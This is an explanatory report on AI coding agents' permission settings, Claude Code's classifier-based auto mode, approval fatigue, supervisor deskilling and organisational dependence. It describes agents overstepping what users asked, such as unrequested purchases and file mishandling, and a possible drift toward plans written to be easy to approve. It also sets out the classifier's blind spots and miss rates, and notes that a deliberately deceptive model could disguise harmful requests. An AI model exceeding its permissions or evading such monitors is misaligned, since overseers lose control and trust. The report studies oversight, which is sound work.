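The trends show that the amount of work to oversee is growing much faster than the number of people available to oversee it. Suppose a researcher needs 45 minutes to review an agent's output from an eight-hour day. At OpenAI's August ratio of 3.1 agent days per human day, reviewing everything would take about two hours and 20 minutes of each working day. At a ratio of ten, it would take seven and a half hours, leaving almost no time for anything else. The 45 minutes is hypothetical, and good automated tests could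 reduce it a great deal. Still, as agent work grows, an organisation with a fixed staff has to make review faster, check only a sample or let some work through unread. Better review tools would allow agent work to grow without reducing oversight, and the fourth premise of the path-dependence claim concerns whether those tools will improve fast enough.

The evidence is less informative about the premise that organisations grant autonomy step by step. A smooth rise across all of a product's users could come from many small steps, or equally from new users who arrive with bigger projects and grant full autonomy from the start. Telling these apart requires following how people's settings change as they gain experience. Anthropic has some data on this, which show users approving fewer individual actions over time. Longer turns and harder tasks do not indicate how difficult it would be to take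 autonomy back. A firm might leave its agent running all night and still be able to require approval again the next morning, if it has kept the people who know how to review the work.

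## How users and vendors loosen permission settings

The easiest way to give an agent more autonomy is to change a setting. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, is a useful example because Anthropic has published figures on how people use its permission settings and has changed the default for new sessions. Until August 2026, Claude Code normally asked the user before every file write and every shell command (a typed instruction to the computer). Now, by default, a second AI model reviews the agent's actions, and the user sees few requests for approval. Many users had loosened their own settings before this change.

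### What each setting does

Suppose the payroll firm's coding agent has written a short Python program to correct a rounding error in the salary table, and now wants to run it. What happens next depends on the setting:

- With permission prompts, which Anthropic calls Manual mode, Claude Code shows the command and waits for the user to approve it.
- With an allow-rule, the user has approved certain commands in advance, and Claude Code runs any command that matches. The rule can cover one specific test or every Python program.
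- With bypass, Claude Code runs almost everything immediately. Users turn this on with an option named "dangerously-skip-permissions".
- With a sandbox, the operating system limits which files and network addresses the program can reach.
- With auto mode, a separate model called the classifier checks the command and either allows or blocks it.

A sandbox can be combined with any of the other options, since it limits what a command can do rather than whether it runs. It also takes the most work to maintain. According to Anthropic's March 2026 engineering post *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, each new capability needs configuring, and anything that needs network access breaks the isolation.

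People write broad allow-rules to stop prompts about harmless scripts, but these rules are much closer to bypass than they look. A Python program can delete files, read passwords and send data over the internet, so a user who approves all Python programs has approved nearly any action.

Claude Code also has a plan mode, in which the agent studies the problem and proposes a plan but edits nothing until the user accepts it.

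### How users loosen their settings

In Anthropic's February study of agent autonomy, Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve, in which the agent never asks for permission, in about 20% of sessions. Among users with about 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. The share rose gradually with experience, which fits the premise that organisations grant autonomy step by step.

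The curve is weaker evidence for that premise than it seems. It covers only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time of the study had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been more permissive from the start. Claude Code also started everyone on manual approval at the time, so users who wanted a different setting could only move towards more autonomy.

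By the summer, loose settings were common. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that in June, 49.5% of active command-line users had handwritten a rule allowing shell commands, and that the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. About 62% had used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command, and 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. Many of the handwritten rules were very broad. 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python. Anthropic doesn't say whether these are percentages of all users or only of those with a rule. Either way, about half or more of the users who had written a rule had allowed almost any command.

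According to Anthropic, users who still saw prompts approved 93% of them in March and 97% in August. The company attributes much of this to approval fatigue, in which people who face many prompts stop paying attention to what they approve.

An approval rate alone doesn't prove that users are fatigued, though. If 97 of every 100 requests are harmless, a perfect reviewer approves 97. OpenAI's automated reviewer for its own coding agent, which can't get tired, approves about 99%. The rise from 93% to 97% could also mean that newer models make fewer bad requests. Allow-rules should have lowered the rate, since they approve routine commands automatically and leave users to review the more unusual ones.

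Better evidence comes from following the same people over time. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) tracked 400 people who repeatedly reviewed pull requests (proposed changes to a shared body of code) from AI agents. Over 11,429 reviews, approval rates rose by 14.5 percentage points as reviewers gained experience, and their line-by-line comments fell by 22%. The agents' pull requests had not become smaller, and approval of human-written ones fell in the same projects over the same period. Approval rose with each reviewer's experience rather than with the calendar date, which is evidence against improvement in the agents' code as the cause, though it might explain part of the rise.

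Developers describe the same habit. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of those who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, probably an underestimate, since few people like to admit this. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

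In a much smaller study, *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 participants said they used "Always Allow" simply to dismiss prompts. But the software may store that click as a standing permission, which will still apply after the user's firm switches to a stronger model. Salerno and colleagues therefore recommend that permission systems avoid treating repeated approvals as stable preferences.

Even attentive users can't judge many prompts from what they show. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files. Auto-approval contributed to 80, and uninformative prompts contributed to 31. A prompt to run "python3 setup.py", for example, looks routine, but the user is approving whatever code that file contains. Most approval prompts in real products show only the raw command on a single line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human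 Interaction Problem* (2026). Developers may click through these prompts because they have correctly concluded that reading them wouldn't help much.

### How auto mode became the default

Anthropic released auto mode on 24 March 2026 as a research preview for its Team plan. *Auto mode for Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) presented it as a middle path between constant permission prompts and bypassing them entirely, but still recommended using it in isolated environments. Auto mode became available to all users on 10 July. It became the default for new sessions on Anthropic's individual and Team plans on 14 August, less than five months after the preview (Hall, *PSA*, 2026).

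Auto mode then became the default for enterprise customers and on cloud platforms. The independent *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) reports that by 12 November, interactive sessions started in auto mode on every plan. On 22 October, Anthropic had also announced that auto mode would become the default in most other Claude apps on Pro, Max and Team plans the following week. The change therefore reached people who use Claude for work other than programming.

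Some sessions still start in Manual mode, including those that other programs launch without specifying a mode and those of organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for US health-privacy law. Administrators can turn auto mode off, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

The new default mostly affected people who had never chosen a setting and had been on manual approval. People who had set a different default kept it, although Claude Code showed some of them a one-time prompt offering to switch. Anyone who launches each session with the bypass option still gets bypass. The change therefore did the least to restrict the most permissive sessions, though Anthropic hopes bypass users will switch to auto mode because it rarely interrupts them.

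Claude Code has also made it easier to leave Manual mode. When it asks to run a shell command, the prompt can now include an option to approve the command and switch to auto mode. This option appears when the user is most likely to be tired of prompts.

### What the classifier blocks

In auto mode, Claude Code first applies the user's own rules, except for very broad allow-rules, such as one covering all Python programs, which it suspends. It then lets the agent read most files and edit those in its working folder without review, and sends most other actions to the classifier. For the many users who had written a broad allow-rule, auto mode is stricter than Manual mode was with that rule in place.

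The classifier receives the user's messages and most of the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the web pages it has retrieved. Anthropic withheld these so that neither the agent nor hostile text on a page could lead the classifier to approve something. According to the March post, a fast filter first gives a yes-or-no answer and blocks when in doubt, and the classifier then reasons through whatever the filter flagged. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic staff's agents, the filter alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the two stages together blocked 0.4%.

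Anthropic's *Permission modes*, the current documentation, lists dozens of actions that the classifier blocks by default. They include:

- downloading code and running it, or sending sensitive data outside the organisation;
- deploying to production, deleting cloud storage in bulk or destroying files that existed before the session;
- granting access permissions, disabling automated checks or approving the agent's own pull request;
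- launching another agent that runs without approval or a sandbox.

Users can authorise many of these actions, but they have to be specific. For example, a user who says only "you can force-push" has not permitted the agent to overwrite a project's shared history, because they haven't said which branch.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually tries a different approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code starts prompting the user again. Approving the prompted action turns auto mode back on. Users can write rules that force a prompt for particular commands. Without such rules, routine decisions return to the user only after the classifier has repeatedly blocked the agent.

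Anthropic has both tightened and loosened the classifier's rules since March. It has added to the list of blocked actions, for example with new rules about cloud credentials. But in March the default rules blocked pushing code directly to a project's main branch, and by November they allowed it if the content passed the other checks and the project's own protections permitted it. In March, Claude Code also ended any unattended run that reached the limit on blocks. Now it refuses the action and the agent continues working. An automated check can therefore loosen over time too, though this happens because the vendor's engineers decide to change it, not because a user gets tired.

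Auto mode also reduces another kind of oversight. According to the documentation, it nudges Claude to keep working without stopping to ask clarifying questions. In its February study, Anthropic described such stops as an important kind of oversight and found that on complex tasks Claude stopped to ask more often than people interrupted it.

### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic's main evidence for auto mode is an experiment it commissioned from a research vendor. The vendor had 1,053 paid testers do coding work with Claude Code in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous commands never ran. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study was measuring. Anthropic then ran the classifier on the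 same commands.

People stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the classifier stopped 89%. Anthropic's figures imply this breakdown:

| | Tester stopped it | Tester approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

People rarely caught what the classifier missed. They stopped six (5%) of the 116 commands that got past it, compared with 15% of the commands it blocked. Requiring approval from both the classifier and a person would have raised the share of commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%, but would have kept every prompt.

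The share of dangerous commands that people stopped also fell as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Anthropic says developers can face dozens or hundreds of prompts a day, so many would reach 50 in a normal day's work.

The testers had less reason to be careful than a developer at work, because they weren't working on their own projects and would have lost nothing from a deleted database. Knowing that someone was evaluating them may have made them more careful, but probably not enough to offset this. Anthropic, which commissioned the study, also wanted to make the change that the result supports.

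The experiment tested only dangerous commands, so a reviewer who refused everything would have scored 100%. The classifier's low rate of false alarms was measured in a separate test on Anthropic's own staff. The planted commands were also clearly dangerous, whereas agents often cause trouble by going slightly beyond what the user wanted. In March, Anthropic tested the classifier on 52 real actions of that kind, and it missed 17% of them. The sample was small, so the true miss rate could easily be 10% or 30%. In most of these misses, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. Anthropic wrote that for someone who approves every action carefully, auto mode is "arguably a regression".

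How many people fit that description depends partly on what they have to review. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated assistant through a day of errands. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages. Participants who were asked to approve each action individually blocked 59.6% of these actions, more than four times the rate in Anthropic's experiment.

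The two figures aren't directly comparable, because some of Yan's participants may have welcomed the lounge pass, while nobody would welcome a command that wipes a disk. But Yan's study suggests that 13.6% is not a fixed limit on human attention. Its participants saw 18 prompts in plain language and should have refused more than a third of them. Developers see far more prompts, in code, and almost all of them are harmless.

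Yan's other results are less encouraging about human approval. In one group, an automated reviewer referred all seven excessive actions to the users, who approved 46% of them. A third group wrote rules in advance, chose "ask me" for 114 of the 140, and then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about under those rules. Better filtering therefore has limited benefit if the person making the final decision tends to approve.

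Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged between May and June. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions. This is much weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose the mode. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at the payroll company Gusto who uses auto mode for most work but checks each action by hand when the agent touches live infrastructure. If many people do this, manual sessions will contain more serious harm even if manual review works better.

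### What other vendors have done

OpenAI introduced a similar system for its coding agent, Codex, in April 2026. Codex does most of its work inside a sandbox, and when it needs to do something outside, a second agent can decide whether to allow it, in place of the user (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026, *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*). In their illustration, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stay inside the sandbox and 720 go to the reviewing agent. The reviewer approves 713 and refuses seven, and Codex finds another way to proceed after four of the refusals. The other three stop for a person, compared with 720 under manual approval.

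OpenAI had seen the same behaviour Anthropic describes. Users switched off all restrictions, wrote rules allowing any command that began with "python", and approved commands they didn't understand. In its documentation, OpenAI calls auto-review "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the sandbox keeps the same limits whoever does the reviewing.

OpenAI has been slower to change its default. In May, Codex still sent approval requests to the user by default, according to *Codex CLI Granular Approval Policies and the Auto-Review Subagent* (2026). In August, OpenAI let users turn on auto-review with one option instead of three settings, according to *Codex CLI v0.147.0* (2026). Later that month, it retired a policy for unfamiliar code that prompted the user before every command that changed anything, even if the sandbox already restricted the command. *Codex CLI Permission Hardening*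 (2026) describes that policy as a second layer of protection. Removing it leaves users more dependent on the sandbox, although approval fatigue doesn't weaken a sandbox's restrictions.

Two vendors can't represent the whole industry, because vendors set different limits. Salerno and colleagues note that GitHub's coding agent can push code to its own branch but not to a project's main branch, whereas Claude Code's classifier now allows pushes to the main branch by default. But many vendors give users the same basic choice. Michael and Roesner's comparison of five commercial agents, cited by Yan, found that users often had to choose between repeated approvals and automated review that they could not inspect.

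### Two readings of the change

Claude Code users stopped reading the permission prompts, and Anthropic cited their inattention as a reason to drop prompts from the default settings. This can be read as the vendor removing a human check that had already weakened, or as the vendor replacing a weak check with a stronger one.

For obviously dangerous commands, the evidence favours replacing permission prompts with the classifier. The testers stopped only 17% of these commands at first and 5% later. Most of the gap between them and the classifier was there before fatigue had much time to develop. Keeping the prompts for the sake of human oversight would have let through more than four in five of these commands.

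Replacing step-by-step approval with another form of supervision is only reassuring, however, if the new form works. Anthropic's best evidence that it does is that experienced users interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. Anthropic takes this as a sign of active monitoring, in which people stop approving each step but keep watching and intervene when necessary.

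The reasons people interrupted make this weaker evidence about safety. About 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other times, users had enough help already or wanted to take the next step themselves. Anthropic also acknowledges that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input. Even experienced users let about ten of every eleven turns run without interruption.

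Interrupting an agent also requires someone to be present. Anthropic collected these figures before auto mode existed, and Vorwerck reports that Claude now works nine times as long between interruptions as under the old default. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, said that he started an agent at 10 p.m., that it ran until 5 a.m., and that he found three pull requests in the morning. He could review the finished code but could not have interrupted the agent if it had made a mistake overnight.

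Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents, 13 times the rate for individual permission requests. A plan describes in ordinary language what the agent intends to do, before it does the work. The same people who click through commands evidently do exercise judgement when they have something worth judging. Some of these rejections will be ordinary requests for changes rather than objections to something unsafe. But they show that people still control the direction of the work, which matters if agents are weaker at judgement than at execution. If the user accepts a plan and lets the agent carry it out in auto mode, routine steps such as reading and editing project files go ahead without review. A classifier checks the riskier steps, but if it misses a harmful one, the user gets no prompt.

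Evidence from a stronger model would help to tell which of the two readings is right. If auto mode is a real replacement, the classifier should keep catching dangerous actions as agents improve, and users should keep rejecting plans and interrupting at similar rates. Vendors can upgrade the classifier along with the agent. Anthropic moved its default classifier from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to Sonnet 5 between March and November. Apollo Research, a safety company, attacked the system, and after Anthropic strengthened it, the share of Apollo's attacks that got through fell from 12% to 7%. OpenAI found that more powerful models made better reviewers.

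If people have simply stopped checking over time, a stronger model will start work in sessions that already run without prompts, and people will question it less because its work looks better. They will probably reject fewer plans, as they already reject fewer commands. If the classifier also began to miss more actions it should block, users would be slow to notice, because nothing appears on the screen when it wrongly allows one. Trębacz and colleagues warn that auto-review does not protect against a model that deliberately hides its intentions, because it could make a harmful request look harmless.

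If the classifier's miss rate stayed constant, the harm would still grow with the number of actions agents take. Suppose that one action in 10,000 is dangerous and the classifier misses 17% of those. At a firm whose agents take 100,000 actions a month, an average of 1.7 dangerous actions would get through each month. At a million actions a month, 17 would. To prevent this increase, the classifier has to improve as agents do more work, or dangerous actions have to become a smaller share of what agents attempt.

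Permission settings alone do not seem to lock anyone in, because the software makes them easy to reverse. A user can return to Manual mode with one keystroke, and Anthropic can turn auto mode off from its own servers, after which new sessions start in Manual mode. But a restored permission prompt helps only if the person reading it still pays attention and can recognise a dangerous command.

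## What long use of agents does to the people who supervise them

People who supervise an agent that is nearly always right may stop checking its work closely because they almost never find a problem, which psychologists call automation complacency. They may also get worse at doing the work themselves through lack of practice, which is known as deskilling.

Reviewers can become complacent simply because harmful changes are rare, even without the flood of prompts that dulled Anthropic's testers over a session. Suppose a reviewer at the payroll firm needs five minutes to check each change the agent makes, and one change in 1,000 is harmful. Even a reviewer who never missed anything would read for 83 hours on average to find one. If the agent improves until only one change in 10,000 is harmful, finding one takes 833 hours, or about five months of full-time work. Few people can stay alert for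 that long, and someone who sees two or three faults a year gets very little practice at recognising them.

Attention probably recovers much faster than skill. If the agent wiped a customer's records, everyone at the firm would be reading its changes closely by the afternoon, but people who couldn't understand the code that morning still wouldn't understand it.

### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

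Both problems are much older than AI agents. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is about the operators of industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. Designers often automate a plant because they think the operator is unreliable, but they leave the operator the tasks they couldn't work out how to automate. These are mostly watching the machine and taking over when it goes wrong.

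Taking over from an automated system requires practice. An experienced operator can move an industrial process to a new level in a few smooth actions, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. An operator who has spent a long time only watching may perform like a beginner again, and will have to take over when something has already gone wrong and the job is harder than usual. The operator also lacks context. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come in 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. A programmer who has to repair a problem in the middle of an agent's seven-hour overnight run has had no such preparation.

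Automated systems are also hard to watch. Bainbridge cited experiments showing that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour. An automatic alarm can watch instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. Plants sometimes made operators write down readings to keep them attentive, but people can copy numbers without taking them in. Someone supervising an agent can similarly click "approve" on a command without taking in what it does.

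Bainbridge also saw a problem that practice can't solve. If a plant uses a computer because it makes better decisions than people do, the operator can't check those decisions one by one and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation may need the greatest investment in training, because its operators rarely get to practise. The payroll firm did the opposite when it moved four of its six reviewers to other jobs. The comparison with industrial plants is limited because many of Bainbridge's examples give operators only seconds or minutes to respond, and she acknowledges that people can be impressive problem solvers when they aren't rushed. A reviewer can often spend a day on an agent's code, but not on a payment the agent is about to send.

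### The case that agents wear down their supervisors

Mitchell and colleagues apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and summarise it as "oversight degrades the overseer". In their account, the person supervising an agent is usually also the person who wants the task finished. The supervisor has to keep track of the agent's plan, reasoning, choice of tools and results, which arrive faster than the supervisor can read them.

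People who supervise agents take shortcuts. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. The first shortcut makes it less reassuring that Claude Code users often reject plans, since reading a plan carefully protects the user only if the agent follows it.

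The paper draws on other people's studies to make a good case that people over-trust automated suggestions and that current agent interfaces do little to prevent this. Its claim that supervisors get steadily worse at supervising is more of an inference. Some of the evidence comes from other uses of AI, including an early study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. The paper calls for research on how supervisors' abilities decline in real deployments.

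Their slogan also doesn't distinguish between using AI to do a job and checking the AI's work. People lose practice when they hand over the job, but they can get some from checking if they work through what the agent did.

The most speculative part of the paper suggests a feedback loop between tired supervisors and the training of new models. A tired supervisor approves a plan because it reads smoothly. If the developer counts that approval as a success and trains on it, the next model learns to write plans that are easy to approve, with confident summaries and fewer awkward details. Supervisors then have less to question and approve more. This could happen without anyone intending it, though the paper has no measurements of it.

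Mitchell and colleagues also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine gives people a document to judge, whereas an agent asks them to authorise actions in a plan already under way, and that agents are improving too quickly for people to catch up. This is a fair point about how hard the job is, but it doesn't establish that people fail to adapt, which would have to be measured.

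### Colonoscopies with the AI switched off

The best-known measurement comes from medicine. During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021. The centres used it on some dates and not others, so the same doctors kept doing some examinations without it. The researchers compared 795 unassisted examinations from the three months before the AI arrived with 648 from the three months after.

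The share of unassisted examinations in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). All 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had an average of almost 28 years' experience. The researchers told The Hospitalist that they had expected experienced doctors to be less affected.

The researchers didn't randomise the before-and-after comparison, so something else may have changed at the same time. Patients in the second period were slightly younger and more often male, though the drop remained after adjusting for age and sex. The number of advanced adenomas per examination stayed at about 0.06, so the doctors may have been missing mainly the less dangerous growths. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence of clinicians losing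 skill and suggested seasonal variation as another possible explanation.

Even if AI caused the whole drop, the doctors may not have lost skill, because an ability built up over 28 years is unlikely to fade much in three months. They may instead have got used to waiting for the AI to mark the screen. An earlier eye-tracking study found that doctors' eyes moved less when such a system was running. The habit of waiting should wear off once the AI is gone.

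*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The researchers counted the examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
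|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced doctors (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after losing the AI than before they had it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect on the Polish doctors may be temporary, since those doctors were still using AI on other days during the period when researchers measured them.

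This is the best evidence against lasting harm, but not conclusive. The confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28% to about 23%. AI hadn't improved their results, so they may never have relied on it. Three of the seven inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, and the group's growing experience could hide a loss of skill. Given both studies, a short-term drop in attention seems more likely than lasting damage to experts' skill.

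### Programmers who never learn the skill

A beginner who uses AI has no earlier skill to fall back on. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library that none of them had used. Half had access to a chat assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

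The group with AI scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, which is about 15% of the total (the paper says 17%). The effect size (Cohen's d) was 0.74, so if scores follow a bell curve, the average person without AI did better than about 77% of those with it. The gap was largest on questions about finding and diagnosing errors, the skill a supervisor most needs. This is probably because people without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them, with a median of three, compared with one in the AI group. The AI group wasn't significantly faster.

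Quiz scores seemed to depend heavily on how people used the assistant. Groups that asked for explanations or asked only conceptual questions averaged 65% to 86%, while groups that had it write or debug the code for them averaged 24% to 39%. Each group had only two to seven people. Participants also chose their own approach, so the more curious or capable programmers may simply have asked better questions.

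That experiment lasted about an hour and used a chat assistant, which leaves more of the work to the user than an agent does. *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent. In that study, 54 computer science students built a simple web game with either an agent that edited the code directly or a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples. The students with the agent produced more accurate games but did much worse on questions about their own code, with an effect size above 0.8.

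When the students later had to extend their games without the agent, those who had used it did little better than the others, despite starting with better code. Students who accepted the agent's changes one file at a time understood more than those who had changes accepted automatically (78% against 62% on the questions), but they still scored below the chatbot group's average. There were only seven of them, and they had started with slightly more knowledge. Reviewing an agent's work may preserve some understanding, though less than writing the code does.

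The students knew that they understood less, but preferred the agent anyway. One rarely reviewed its changes, despite expecting this to be "detrimental in the long run". In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a logic-puzzle experiment, people used AI help more when it cost them less, and those who asked for it did worse once it was gone. This may be partly because people who were already struggling asked for more help.

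People in these experiments finished a task without learning what it would normally have taught them, which matters most for people at the start of their careers. None of the experiments shows that anyone lost an ability they already had.

### Why expertise is slow to restore

A user can turn permission prompts back on with one keystroke, but training someone to judge them takes years. After a year and a half, the payroll firm could probably bring back its four reviewers, though they would be a little out of practice. After 15 years, some would have retired, and their replacements might never have worked without an agent.

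Today's supervisors mostly learned their trade before agents existed. Bainbridge likewise noted in 1983 that former manual operators were monitoring automated plants, and that later operators could not be expected to have their skills. So if a firm's reviewers still catch the agent's mistakes, that is little evidence of how well the next generation will do.

The delay also makes a shortage hard to see coming. Suppose an industry has 1,000 qualified reviewers, of whom 10% leave each year. Training takes five years, and 100 people start it annually, so the total stays constant. If employers then halve the intake because agents do the junior work, the total stays at 1,000 for five years, because the larger groups already in training continue to qualify. In year six it drops to 950. Even if employers notice at once and restore the old intake, the total keeps falling until year 11, when it reaches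 about 766, and it only gets back to around 900 in year 19.

These numbers are invented, and with better tools the industry might need fewer reviewers or be able to train them faster. But the example shows how a decision that looks harmless for five years can take more than a decade to undo.

Training can also get worse even when the number of trainees doesn't fall. *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026) interviewed junior software developers, most of whom thought that learning with AI was shallower. In 12 of 13 accounts, the juniors no longer asked senior colleagues how to implement something, because AI had already answered. They still asked about architecture and business rules, which are arguably better uses of a senior's time. It is unclear whether people can learn to judge an architecture without having struggled with the details.

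Some people will probably still become experts. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming site, from 2018 to 2025. Users whose practice looked more AI-assisted tended to improve more slowly, except those who had reached elite contests. The paper's explanation is that contests without AI select for people who use AI to add to their practice rather than replace it.

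Employers may find it harder to tell who can review an agent's work. In Balepur and colleagues' experiment, students with weak coding knowledge produced games as accurate as those of stronger students when both had the agent, but they understood their games less well. A firm that promotes reviewers based on their agent-assisted output could easily choose someone who can't review.

### The calculator objection

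Losing a skill isn't always a problem. Most people do long division worse than their grandparents did, and calculators have made this unimportant. If agents write better code than people, perhaps nobody needs to stay good at writing it.

The colonoscopy figures partly support this objection. Budzyń and colleagues cite a combined analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised adenoma detection by 8.1 percentage points. If doctors lose 6 points whenever the AI is off, a hospital's overall detection rate still rises as long as the AI is on for more than about 43% of examinations. The gain may be smaller in everyday practice, as it was for Norway's experienced doctors, but a hospital whose AI works and is always on has little reason to worry about how its doctors perform without it. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre, which collects scientists' comments for journalists, summarised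 this side of the argument as "who cares if more cancer is identified". The expert countered that a biased AI could repeat its mistakes on a massive scale if nobody supervised it.

The comparison with calculators fails because agents need supervision, whereas a calculator is practically always right and can't delete anything. An agent's supervisor is there for when the agent is wrong, so the supervisor may need skill even if the agent performs well on average.

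This reply works only if a skilled person could detect the agent's failures. If nobody could, practice doesn't help, and the human check never gave much protection. Anthropic's testers caught hardly any of the dangerous commands that the classifier missed. A careful expert might do much better, but the result is a reason not to assume that people will catch failures that automated checks miss.

METR's tests suggest that people still have an advantage in judgement. The skills most worth preserving are therefore probably the ability to notice that an agent has misunderstood the goal, or that a technically correct change will hurt a customer. Remembering the exact syntax of a command matters much less. But judgement may depend on more basic knowledge. In Balepur and colleagues' study, students who knew more about coding beforehand understood their programs better, whether or not they used the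 agent. If agents overtake people in judgement too, there will be less reason to preserve these skills or to rely on human supervisors.

### What nobody has measured

The evidence for a short-term effect is reasonably good, but evidence for lasting harm is mostly missing. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) attributes this to a gap between two kinds of data. Experiments can test what people learn, but they are small and short. Companies' usage records cover huge numbers of people but show only what they produce with AI, which is weak evidence of what they could do alone. The paper doesn't claim that AI is already eroding learning on a large scale.

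A convincing study would follow supervisors of agents for several years and regularly test them without AI on work with planted faults. It would also test them after a few months away from agents, to see whether any loss was permanent. For the path-dependence claim, the recovery time matters more than the size of the initial drop in skill. Deskilling adds little to the cost of restoring oversight if supervisors regain their old ability after two weeks of practice, but it could be the largest part of that cost if they need two years.

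Such a study would need a comparison group that works without AI, which is already hard to find. In two of Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, 35% and about 25% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, so the researchers had to switch to a platform that let them record participants' screens.

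## How agents become built into software and organisations

Even if a firm's reviewers keep all their skills, the firm can find it hard to remove an agent because other things come to depend on it. At the payroll firm, five such dependencies have built up around the coding agent over a year and a half. The firm would have to deal with each of them to remove the agent, but a stronger model would take them all over as soon as an engineer changed the model's name in the settings file.

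| What has built up | What the firm must do to manage without an agent | What a stronger model takes over |
|---|---|---|
| Passwords and permissions | Cancel them and give people the access they need to do the work | All of the access, immediately |
| Connections to other software | Give staff another way to do what went through them | All of the connections, if the model works with the same protocol |
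| Code that only agents have read closely | Have people study it or rewrite it | The job of maintaining it |
| Other agents that use its output | Find another source for their input, or switch them off too | The same dependent agents, which accept its output as they did the old model's |
| Redesigned jobs | Hire or move people and teach them the work | The whole workload, with the same few supervisors |

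### Access that outlasts the model

Standing access is permission that stays valid until somebody cancels it. The payroll firm could instead give its agent access to the salary database for one task and withdraw it an hour later, but that is awkward for an agent that has to react at any time of day. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 30 prominent agent products. On six business platforms, including Microsoft's and Google's, agents, once built, often start work when an email arrives or a database changes, and work without human involvement.

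A stronger model inherits standing access because the database checks the password, not which model is using it. HubSpot, which sells marketing and sales software, automatically selects the model for its customers' agents, so a more capable model could start using a customer's permissions without the customer choosing it. The law isn't well prepared for this. According to *Regulating AI Agents*, the European Union's AI Act assumes that a system's risks stay fairly stable after deployment, and it divides obligations between the company that makes the model, the company that builds the system and the organisation that uses it. Each could reasonably think that another was responsible for reassessing the new model.

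Cancelling a password takes a minute. Finding out what will stop working afterwards can take much longer, particularly if nobody kept a list.

Agents also need a way to reach other software, and shared protocols have made this much easier. The most common is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024. At the payroll firm it would work like this:

1. The firm runs a small program, called a server, in front of its salary database.
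2. The server gives the agent's software a list of actions, such as looking up an employee or changing a salary, and the details each one requires.
3. The model picks an action and fills in the details.
4. The server carries out the action with the access the firm has given it, and returns the result.

Connecting five kinds of agent to 20 services could take 100 separate connectors. A shared protocol reduces this to 25 implementations, because each agent and each service has to support it only once.

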